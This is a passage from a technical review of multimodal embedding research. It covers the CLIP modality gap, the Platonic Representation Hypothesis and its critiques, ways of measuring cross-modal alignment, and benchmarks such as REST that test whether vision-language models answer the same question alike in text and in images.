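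They also trained two models from scratch on COCO. With ordinary initialisation, the gap started at 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other model, they first rotated the text embeddings to lie on top of the image embeddings, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04, but it still grew to 0.75. The initial separation between the cones therefore accounts for some of the final gap, but more than half of it appeared even when the embeddings started together.

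### The contrastive loss and its temperature

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tried to remove every suspected cause of the gap except the loss. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images, and transformed one encoder's output so that the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start. They then trained the encoders on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero.

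The distance between the means grew only from 0.00 to 0.06, but a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary, went from 50% to 100% accuracy at identifying which encoder had produced an embedding. Even a tiny offset allows perfect separation if the embeddings hardly vary in that direction. The experiment shows that contrastive training can separate two encoders of the same modality. But the offset is less than a tenth of CLIP's, so it leaves most of CLIP's gap unexplained.

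Mager and colleagues produced a much larger separation between two image encoders. Both encoders had the same architecture and initial weights, so they embedded every image identically at the start. During training, each encoder received a different version of the same handwritten digit, altered by random rotations, crops and noise. At a temperature of 0.01, their embeddings drifted 0.75 apart and a linear classifier could distinguish them perfectly. The distance fell steadily as the temperature rose, reaching 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. Above roughly that temperature, the classifier did no better than chance.

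They explain this by how heavily the loss penalises mistakes. Suppose the match for an image has a similarity of 0.50, a wrong candidate has 0.60, and the encoders can't correct the order. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this row is about 10. If the encoders compress all similarities towards their mean until the two scores are 0.01 apart, the order is still wrong but the loss falls to 1.3. At a temperature of 1, the same compression lowers the loss only from 0.74 to 0.70. Low temperatures therefore favour a narrow range of similarities, which the encoders can get, for example, by packing one modality into a tight cluster away from the other. This shows why a gap adds little to the loss at low temperatures, but it doesn't prove that training has to produce one.

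### Captions that omit most of the image

A photograph contains far more detail than its caption. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) argues that this information imbalance is the main cause of the gap. The image encoder can't reliably predict which details the caption will mention, and this limits how closely it can match the caption's embedding. Once training reaches this limit, it can lower the loss further only by reducing the similarity of mismatched pairs. Since CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, this pushes the two modalities apart.

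A test of this idea used generated images of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The images stayed the same, but the captions mentioned between one and all of these attributes. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. With full captions, training closed the gap even when it was large at the start.

They repeated the test on real data by training CLIP models on about 12 million web images, paired with full captions, half of each caption, or a quarter of it. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. Shortening a caption also makes it vaguer and less like ordinary English, so this test isolates the effect of information less cleanly than the digit test does.

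A short caption leaves out information and so fits many images, which should make the model's probabilities less certain. A model can lower its certainty by raising its temperature or by changing its embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with a fixed one. Both versions reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the gap grew considerably more when the temperature was fixed.

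### Which explanations are compatible?

Chowers and colleagues show how the initial cones and the loss can together maintain the gap. They find that when two tight clusters start far apart, early training mainly flattens each cluster along the line between them, so all images soon have nearly the same coordinate in that direction, as do all texts. A text's own image then pulls it across the gap, while the images in the denominator of the loss push it back. If the probabilities assigned to each text add up to one across all images, the pull and the push cancel exactly. Training continues to align the modalities in every other direction but does not change the offset. The proof assumes that these sums equal one from some point onwards, which was approximately true late in their simulations but not early on.

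However, separate cones are neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. Gaps appeared in the runs where the embeddings overlapped at the start, and a large initial gap closed when captions were complete. Information imbalance can't be necessary either, at least in the strict sense of one modality containing more information than the other. The two altered digits in Mager and colleagues' experiment came from the same process, so neither contained more information on average.

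However, each altered digit lacked details that the other had, which makes some matches hard to get right. Hard matches may be common to most of these results. Liang and colleagues simulated six image-text pairs on a sphere and found that closing the gap raised the loss only when the images in two of the pairs were closer to each other's texts than to their own. Sparse captions would be a major source of such matching errors in real data. In the experiment by Fahim and colleagues, where training removed all errors, the means stayed very close. The most plausible account is that low temperatures and unavoidable matching errors together produce most of the gap, and separate starting points add to it. None of these studies trained a model from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs, so this account is untested at CLIP's scale.

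The size of the gap also depends on the size of the embeddings and on whether images and texts share an encoder. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with smaller embeddings, the gap was 0.66 with 128 dimensions, 0.31 with 64 and 0.10 with 32. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2025) trained a model that processes images and texts with the same transformer and projection layer. The average similarity of matched COCO pairs was 0.62, compared with 0.47 for separate encoders. We would expect this if the gap arises partly because separate encoders are free to drift apart.

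### What happens when researchers close the gap

The method that needs the least computation is centring, which subtracts the mean image embedding from every image and the mean text embedding from every text, then scales the results back to length one. Liu and colleagues study its effect by dividing the gap into two parts. The centroid gap is the usual distance between the means, and the distribution gap is one minus the average similarity of matched pairs after centring. Centring reduced the centroid gap from 0.686 to 0.020 but left the distribution gap at 0.685.

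The distribution gap is by definition what remains after centring, so it is not surprising that centring left it unchanged. The size of the gap is more informative. Removing almost the whole distance between the means raised the average similarity of matched pairs only from 0.267 to 0.315.

Liu's team also fine-tuned CLIP with a loss that reduces both parts of the gap. The table includes a mild and a strong version. Retrieval is the percentage of images for which the top-ranked caption is correct. The caption score measures how well a text generator trained only on text embeddings describes images when given image embeddings.

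| Version of CLIP | Matched similarity | Distribution gap | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.267 | 0.685 | 62.6% | 53.4% | 0.210 |
| Centred | 0.315 | 0.685 | 60.2% | 43.7% | 0.227 |
| Fine-tuned, mild | 0.755 | 0.554 | 57.8% | 48.6% | 0.254 |
| Fine-tuned, strong | 0.870 | 0.441 | 54.9% | 45.5% | 0.330 |

Centring made retrieval much worse. This can happen because, as derived above, subtracting the mean image lowers each caption's score by x̄ · t, and both this amount and the rescaling differ between captions. Fine-tuning improved captioning, where one modality has to replace the other, but reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

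Liu and colleagues argue that the distribution gap determines whether image and text embeddings are interchangeable, because it predicts the caption score almost perfectly across the settings of their method (R² = 0.986). But those settings differ only in the strength of one adjustment, and many quantities would change together as that strength varied. Eslami and de Melo's model has a distribution gap of 0.550, smaller than CLIP's, but a caption score of only 0.112. Liu's team attribute the low score to the model's weaker representations.

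Mager and colleagues instead changed the mismatched pairs in the loss. For a fraction of the pairs in each batch, they swap the image and text embeddings before computing the table of similarities. The diagonal still compares each image with its own caption, but some of the mismatched cells now compare two images or two texts. If the modalities drift apart, similarities in these cells stay high while those on the diagonal fall, so the loss rises. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with this loss and several alternatives:

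| Loss | Gap | Retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra terms for alignment and uniformity | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| Mixed, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Mixed, 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Swapping 1% of the pairs removed most of the gap without hurting retrieval, and ImageNet accuracy rose by about two points. The loss with extra terms produced the same gap of 0.12, but accuracy was ten points lower than with the mixed loss. The distance between the means is therefore a poor measure of how useful the embeddings are.

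The extra terms come from Fahim and colleagues, who found that adding them slightly improved zero-shot classification. Their version of CLIP had a newly initialised final layer and only 128 numbers per embedding, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 13% before they added the terms. An improvement to such a weak model may not carry over to a full-sized one.

Comparisons between existing models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap was associated with slightly better performance. But model and embedding size correlated more strongly with performance, and when they controlled for such factors, a larger gap was associated with worse performance.

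Closing the gap can also make rankings more stable. Chowers and colleagues first remove the part of the gap vector that would change rankings, then move the text embeddings along the remainder. Accuracy stays the same, as expected from the derivation. But if noise ε shifts a text embedding t, its squared distance from an image embedding x changes by −2(x − t) · ε + ‖ε‖², and the first term tends to be smaller in magnitude when x and t are closer. Under random noise and rounding, the moved embeddings kept their nearest neighbours more often than the originals. Accuracy on reworded answers also improved in a multiple-choice test about images.

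How much of the gap to close seems to depend on the task. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) moved image and text embeddings towards each other in eleven steps, from no shift to a full one. At each step they trained a linear classifier on the combined embeddings, using four models and eight datasets. Moderate shifts generally improved the results. Full shifts sometimes made them slightly worse, particularly for models trained on medical data and tested on photographs of the retina. They suggest that complete overlap removes information specific to one modality. A constant shift can't do this by itself, because a linear classifier can cancel it by adjusting its bias term. The differences in results must come from rescaling the vectors or from how easily the classifier trains on them.

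### Similarity thresholds in an audit

An auditor cannot rely on a fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.5, to decide whether a picture and its description are equivalent, because the average similarity of matched pairs varies with both the model and the data. The average was below 0.5 in the original CLIP model that Liu and colleagues tested, but 0.87 in their strongly fine-tuned version, which is less accurate on ImageNet. The CLIP model that Eslami and de Melo trained averaged 0.47 for matched pairs from COCO but 0.38 for CIFAR-100 images and their class names.

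A threshold for comparing images with texts also doesn't work for comparing images with each other. Restrepo and colleagues report the length of the mean CLIP embedding for several collections. The square of that length is the average similarity between two items in a collection, which is about 0.94 for chest X-rays and 0.43 for images from Fakeddit, a collection of real and fake news posts. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore be unusually low for two X-rays and high for two Fakeddit images.

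Before rescaling, the average dot product over all combinations of centred images and texts is exactly zero, so a positive score means that a pair is more similar than its image's and text's general scores would predict. Centring does not give different models a common unit, however, and the average matched pair still has a similarity of 0.315 in the original CLIP and 0.559 in the strongly fine-tuned version. Much of the remaining mismatch lies in how each modality arranges its own items, including which ones are neighbours, and centring cannot correct this because it shifts every item in a modality by the same amount.

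Centring also depends on which collection the means come from. If an auditor centres a set of photographs that all show thefts, the mean image contains much of what they have in common, and subtracting it removes part of the content the audit is meant to compare. Means from a broader collection avoid this, but they may leave an offset for the photographs being tested. The auditor can instead check whether each picture is closer to its own description than to other descriptions from the same set. This requires no threshold, but a picture can pass just because the other descriptions fit it even worse.

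## Do image and text embeddings organise the world in the same way?

Image and text embeddings can lie in separate regions of a shared space and still agree on which items are close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks develop this kind of agreement without being trained for it, because networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both derive from the same events, so a network that models either one well must capture something about those events. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

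Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Few representations can support many tasks at once, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks can also represent more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best solution if there is one. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of tasks also resembled each other more. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images.

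The strength of the hypothesis depends on what counts as the same arrangement. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence to one representation "up to some transform". If the transform must be a rotation, every distance must be the same in both models. If it can be any linear map, distances may differ, but relations such as one vector being the sum of two others must carry over. Huh and colleagues accept that the representations may not become identical, because different senses record different things. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

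### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues mainly use mutual nearest-neighbour agreement, the measure of structural agreement introduced earlier. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are item i's lists of nearest images and nearest captions, then for n items

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Suppose a vision model groups five photographs mostly by setting, a language model groups their captions mostly by subject, and we set k to 2.

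| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beagle asleep on a sofa | 2, 5 | 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2. Cat asleep on a sofa | 1, 5 | 1, 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3. Beagle running on a beach | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 4. Surfer on a beach | 3, 5 | 3, 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5. Empty living room | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |

The average is 0.7, only 0.2 above the 0.5 that two random lists of two items out of four would score on average. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for 1,024 items and a k of 10.

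### What happens in larger collections

Koepke and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia comparison with larger galleries, the collections from which each model picks its neighbours. In the original gallery of 1,024 items, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, an agreement of 0.135. In a gallery of 15 million web images and captions, they shared an average of 0.08, an agreement of 0.008.

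A larger gallery is a finer test of whether the two models agree. With 1,024 items, the nearest image is often not very near, and both models may pick out the same item because the gallery contains nothing closer. When the gallery grew to a million items, the average similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for images and from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions, but the two models mostly found different neighbours.

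The test's difficulty can't explain the whole fall, because pairs of models from the same modality kept an agreement of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large galleries. But the agreement of 0.008 between image and text models is still thousands of times the chance level, so the modalities share something. Koepke and colleagues respond that identical representations would share their neighbours in a gallery of any size.

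Agreement stayed stable when k grew to 1% of the gallery. In a gallery of 15 million items, each list then contains 150,000 neighbours. Such lists can show that both models place a car among other vehicles, but not that they agree on which car is most similar. This would matter to someone auditing moral judgements, because a picture of a man taking a wallet from a coat and one of him putting it back could have nearly the same 150,000 neighbours.

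Koepke and colleagues investigated which structure the modalities share, using ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. They measured the rank correlation between the image model's and the text model's pairwise distances, a method called representational similarity analysis. The correlation was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when the remaining directions were added. The remaining directions contain more than noise, since vision models from two different families had a correlation of about 0.82.

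However, their results suggest that the modalities also share some fine structure, at least when the captions are long. When they averaged each ImageNet class, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, where only fine distinctions remain, the correlation was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. Agreement on the ordering of all images at once reached only 51% to 58% of that level.

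Scores can also be low because images and captions do not match one to one. When Koepke and colleagues added generated captions for each image, or generated images for each caption, agreement fell even though they counted any caption of the right image as a match. The usual measure can't fully separate a real difference in organisation from the effect of unequal numbers of images and captions.

### Scores that rise with model size

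Larger models may also appear more alike because of how researchers compute the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects, one from a model's width (the number of entries in its vectors) and one from its depth (the number of layers).

Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) are affected by the width of the embeddings, meaning the number of entries per vector. CKA centres the embeddings, builds one table of dot products among all images and another among all captions, and computes the cosine similarity between the two tables. If both sets of vectors are random and unrelated, with d entries per vector and n items, the result is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, unrelated vectors would score about 0.09 if they had 100 entries each and 0.50 if they had 1,000. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions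 than they have entries, which should make the effect smaller, but it still raises the scores of wide models.

Model depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 768 scores obtained by chance will be well above their average.

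Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the images. They recompute the statistic on many shuffled versions, repeating the search for the best layers each time, and count a score as zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, the rise in agreement with model size largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement remained significant, as we might expect, because its chance level does not depend on width. Agreement on the distances between neighbours did not persist. The team therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

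Koepke and colleagues point out that the neighbour lists in this study covered about 1% of each gallery, so the "local" agreement that remained is coarse. The two studies are compatible if models agree on broad groups of neighbours but disagree on distances and the closest matches.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a statistical model in which networks can agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them. Each item has a few attributes, and each network assigns the attributes its own weights and directions and adds some noise. Two items that share many attributes will be close in any good network, but how close depends on the weights. In the paper's experiments, centring each network's embeddings consistently raised agreement, and language models agreed more on common words than on rare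 ones. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that chance alone explains the effect of width, because wider networks have more room to keep the directions of different attributes apart, which would make a real increase in agreement between their similarities.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, supporters of the hypothesis risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared representation of reality.

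### Do stronger language models still agree more with vision models?

If convergence continues, newer language models should agree with vision models more than older ones do. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia pairs. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, agreement had levelled off, and the trend line from the older models predicted the agreement of recent models less accurately than their average did. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

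*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes the levelling off partly to poor captions. It compares the accuracy of 21 language models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with their agreement with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection with long human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so length alone does not produce the trend. The correlation was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.26 on a collection with short synthetic captions. With only 21 models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance. The trend also depended on the skill tested, since accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, did not correlate significantly with agreement.

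Good captions also raised the level of agreement. Separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, while pairs from the same modality reached about 0.5. CLIP's lower score is less surprising given that its loss acts only indirectly on the similarities within a modality and its text encoder is much smaller than the language models in the comparison. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which is also trained to align images with text, had the highest cross-modal agreement.

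These tests used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they measure the same coarse structure as the original study. Clean, informative captions revealed more of this structure, but the tests do not show whether the models would still share neighbours among millions of items.

### Matching images and captions without any pairs

The shared structure is strong enough to match images with captions without any known pairs. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) start with a set of image embeddings and a set of caption embeddings from separately trained models, with no image and caption belonging together. Their program sorts each set into 30 clusters, then looks for the way of pairing image clusters with caption clusters that best aligns the similarities within each set. It repeats this on 30 random samples and uses the average to estimate which caption matches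 each image. From these estimates it calculates the rotation that best maps the image embeddings onto the caption embeddings, then uses the rotated embeddings to estimate the matches again. It repeats these last two steps for 100 rounds.

Schnaus and colleagues measured the share of candidates that lay closer to an item than its true match did. Random matching gives 0.5. Across 21 combinations of vision and language models on COCO, the average was 0.154, which means that about 770 of 5,000 captions would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from pairs, scored 0.0006, or three captions in 5,000. Using the rotations, they also classified CIFAR-10 images zero-shot with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

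This score is hard to dismiss as inflated, because the program had to find the correspondence without being given any part of it. COCO's images and captions describe the same sorts of scene, which might help, but the average was still 0.236 when the captions came from a different dataset. However, with 770 captions ranked ahead of the right one, the match is far from usable. Schnaus and colleagues call the alignment coarse, and found that clusters correspond more consistently than individual neighbours.

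The method works best when the two models have a high CKA. But computing CKA requires known pairs, so users can't reliably tell from unpaired data whether a new pair of models will align.

### Conditions for a linear map

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that vision and language differ in ways that larger models will not remove. They begin with the conditions under which multiplying by a single matrix (a linear map) can convert every concept's vector in one model into its vector in another.

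Call the concept vectors v₁, v₂ and so on in the first model, and w₁, w₂ and so on in the second. A linear map carries a weighted sum of the v vectors to the same weighted sum of the w vectors, and it carries zero to zero. It can therefore exist only if, for every choice of weights aᵢ,

Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

Gideoni and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient. Analogies are a special case. If king − queen = man − woman in the first model, then king − queen − man + woman is zero there, and it must be zero in the second model too.

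If the similarities vᵢ · vⱼ and wᵢ · wⱼ are equal for all concepts i and j, then a linear map sends each vᵢ to wᵢ and preserves every distance. The squared length of Σ aᵢvᵢ is the sum of all the terms aᵢaⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ), so it equals the squared length of Σ aᵢwᵢ. If one sum is zero, the other is too, so the linear map exists. Because the lengths are equal, the map also preserves distances. If the similarities differ, no linear map from each vᵢ to wᵢ can preserve every distance, but one that changes some distances might still exist.

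### Similarities and analogies in real models

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether pairs of COCO photographs have the same cosine similarity as their captions. They measured the disagreement as the root mean square of the difference across the collection. Two street scenes, for example, had an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of 0.44. Two pictures of a small bird on a branch had an image similarity of −0.06 but a caption similarity of 0.97. The absolute differences in the table are approximate.

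| Models compared | Difference | Relative to two text models |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of a text model (MiniLM) | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of a vision model (DINOv3) | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and MiniLM | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 0.55 | 10.9 |
| MiniLM and CLIP's text encoder | 0.56 | 11.2 |

The mismatch between vision and language is about three times that between two text models, and training on pairs reduced it only slightly in CLIP. But the comparison within each modality uses two sizes of the same model, which we would expect to be unusually alike. A bigger problem is that the measure counts a uniform difference in similarity as a mismatch, although such a difference would leave every list of neighbours unchanged. CLIP's narrow cones raise the similarity of even unrelated images, which is probably why its image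 encoder differs far more from another vision model than from CLIP's text encoder in the last two rows. Some of the mismatch between DINOv3 and MiniLM could also come from a difference in overall similarity.

The theorem also requires the similarities to be exactly equal, and they differ even between the two sizes of DINOv3. It can't show how large a difference is too large. Unequal similarities rule out a distance-preserving map that matches the two spaces exactly, but the rotation that Schnaus and colleagues computed, which preserves distances, still recovered the coarse correspondence.

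For the analogy test, Gideoni and colleagues collected five to ten pictures for each of 746 words and averaged their embeddings. They then tested 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". For each analogy A : B :: C : D, they computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, while every vision model succeeded less than 45%. They conclude that no linear map can preserve the concepts.

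The conclusion is too strong, because the condition depends on the direction of the map. Relations that hold among the text vectors but not among the image vectors rule out an exact map from text to images. A map from images to text instead requires relations among the image vectors to hold among the text vectors, so analogies that hold only in text don't rule it out. In an example from their paper, Gideoni and colleagues give four concepts the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and the vectors (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in the other. No linear map takes the numbers to the vectors, because the fourth number is four times the first but the fourth vector is not. Dropping the second coordinate maps the vectors to the numbers. The adapters in multimodal language models map from images to text.

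Approximate analogies can't settle the question either way. Embeddings from ViT-B, a common size of vision model, have 768 numbers each, so 746 of them can all be linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless every weight is zero. A linear map can then send them to any targets. Such a map could be just a lookup table, so it needs to be tested on new items. Gideoni and colleagues make the same point and test this separately, on concepts they left out of the paired training data.

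He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, fitted a linear regression between the embeddings of COCO images and captions and measured how well it predicted unseen pairs. They found partial agreement in both directions, mostly in the middle and later layers. Turning the photographs grey made no notable difference, but removing the objects or the background reduced agreement. Scrambling the words of the captions weakened the map from images to text more than keeping only the nouns did.

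The choice of words also affects the scores. Many of the analogies involve countries, cities or abstract words, and a random sample of the concepts included "unreasonable" and "smartest". A handful of pictures can hardly show what "unreasonable" means. The low scores therefore reflect both how poorly the pictures represent the words and how vision models organise what they see.

### Would the difference persist at any scale?

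Gideoni and colleagues expect the misalignment to persist because they trace it to the data. If a picture of a single colour is captioned "green", the caption omits the shade, and neither a larger model nor a more complex adapter can recover it. They take this as evidence against a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which the modalities converge completely, but accept that weaker versions probably hold.

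The argument is right that the picture can't be recovered from that caption, but the picture does determine whether "green" is a fitting word. A longer caption could also give the shade that this one leaves out. He and colleagues found that averaging the embeddings of several captions for each image improved agreement, though the gains levelled off at about ten captions. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, after which agreement remained well below the level within a modality. Missing information therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

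The remaining difference seems to lie in which features most affect each model's similarities, and training can change that. An image encoder could ignore shades of green if its training rewarded only what captions usually mention. Its similarities could then match those of the captions, even though photographs contain more information. CLIP's results suggest that training on image-text pairs does not guarantee such a match, but the higher neighbour agreement of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B suggests that a closer match than CLIP's is possible.

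A claim about every scale also needs evidence about scale, and both sides have little of it. In the analogy test, vision models' accuracy rose weakly with size. In the tests by Koepke and colleagues, agreement levelled off as language models improved, even with the largest version of DINOv2, but they left scaling vision and language models together to future work. A more decisive experiment would enlarge both models together, use detailed captions, and measure agreement on close neighbours in a gallery of millions. If agreement then levelled off well below the agreement between two equally large vision models, the case for a lasting difference would be much stronger.

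## Do models judge the same content alike in text and in images?

Structural agreement is weak evidence of how a model will answer. To test whether a model judges the same content alike in text and in images, researchers present the two forms in separate sessions, so that the model can't reuse an earlier answer. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) instead put a picture and a contradictory caption in the same prompt, and found that models differ in which of the two they follow.

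### Early tests of GPT-4V

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, the same questions as text and as images. Most of the images contained only the words or symbols of the question. For one task, the image was a diagram of coloured nodes joined by arrows, and the text version listed the arrows in words. The model had to work out which colour it would reach after a given number of steps. The researchers counted an item as consistent if both answers were right or both were wrong.

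| Task | Correct in text | Correct in images | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Common-sense questions | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Steps through a diagram | 29% | 25% | 77% |
| Equations and calculus | 80% | 58% | 62% |
| Mathematical word problems | 96% | 54% | 58% |

GPT-4V transcribed 87% of the equation pictures correctly. Misreading could therefore account for up to 13 of the 22 points it lost on equations, more than the team's conclusion allows for. The pictures of word problems clearly contained what the model needed. When the team told it to describe each picture in words before answering, its accuracy on them rose from 54% to 96%, the same as in text.

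A follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave a formal definition. Suppose that d is some content, q is a question about it, and K is a conversion from one modality to the other that keeps everything needed to answer q. A model M is consistent if, for all d and q,

M(d, q) = M(K(d), q)

They tested GPT-4V on 50 items per task and checked each conversion by hand. This time they told the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, so that it couldn't turn the picture into words first. Consistency was highest on mathematical word problems, at 92%, although accuracy was no higher than 40% in either form. In the 2023 test, which used word problems from the same collection, consistency was only 58%. It probably rose because, without written reasoning, the model did worse on text and lost most of its advantage there.

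### How REST tests consistency

GPT-4V is now an old model, and 50 items give only rough estimates. The 64% consistency that the second study found for logic questions has a margin of error of about 13 points. In December 2025, van Sprang and colleagues published REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), a larger test that covers 15 models.

REST takes questions from three existing benchmarks: MMLU, the school science questions of ARC, and GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems. It adds 150 new puzzles in which the model solves equations such as 2A + B = 15. No model can have met these puzzles in training. Each question appears in three forms:

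- In the text form, the whole question is typed.
- In the image form, the whole question is a picture of black text on a white background.
- In the mixed form, one part is a picture and the rest is typed. For a multiple-choice question, the picture contains the question and the options are typed. For a word problem, the picture contains the background and the final question is typed.

Accuracy on the mixed form could depend on which part was typed and which was pictured, so the team also swapped the two for four models. Accuracy mostly changed by 1 to 5 points, and neither arrangement was easier for every model.

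A fourth task controls for reading errors by asking the model to transcribe the picture without solving the question. The main scores include only questions where it transcribes every letter and digit correctly. The team also excluded questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained complex mathematical notation. All models could reason step by step before answering, and the team removed random variation in their output where the settings allowed it.

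The main score, the Render-Equivalence Rate (RER), is the share of N questions on which the model f gives the same answer in all three forms:

RER = |{q : f(q_text) = f(q_image) = f(q_mixed)}| / N

The second score, the Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR), depends on correctness. If c(q) is the number of forms in which the model answers q correctly, then

CFR = |{q : c(q) = 1 or 2}| / |{q : c(q) ≥ 1}|

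The denominator leaves out questions that the model never solves, since these show a lack of ability more than a dependence on form. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the word problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three. The difference is 49.2 points, so its CFR is 49.2/85.9, or 57.3%. Its RER on these problems was 37.5%, just above the share it solved in all three forms, so it very rarely gave the same wrong answer three times.

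### Scores on REST

The table gives results for eight of the 15 models. The last column is the share of identical answers on REST+, a harder version described below.

| Model | Identical answers (RER) | Solved in some forms only (CFR) | RER on REST+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
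| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 63.8% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 5.8% |

These scores are averages over four sets of questions and can hide large differences between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical answers to 87.6% of the science questions but only 13.3% of the new puzzles. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 80.8%, slightly above the 14-billion version, but the 72-billion Qwen2.5 scored 83.7%, slightly below the 32-billion version.

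Reading errors explain little of the inconsistency. Including the questions that models misread lowered the RER by at most 1.6 points. However, a model that can transcribe a picture perfectly may still overlook something in it when asked to solve the problem. Asking models to transcribe before solving, which had worked well for GPT-4V, gave mixed results. It raised Phi-4's accuracy on science questions by 9 points but lowered InternVL3-2B's accuracy on the new puzzles from 33.3% to 9.3%.

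Most models did better with text than with images. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini answered 84.4% of typed questions correctly and 77.0% of the same questions shown as images. Models may have done better with text because they had already seen the typed questions in training. Van Sprang and colleagues reject this as the main cause because they still see a preference for text on the new puzzles. But six of the 15 models solved more puzzles from images than from text. InternVL3-2B, for example, solved 33.3% from images and 14.0% from text. Familiarity with the older questions could therefore still explain part of the advantage of text.

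The scores near 90% may not be the highest that models can reach. The team ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking turned off. Both models date from 2025, and newer or larger ones may be more consistent.

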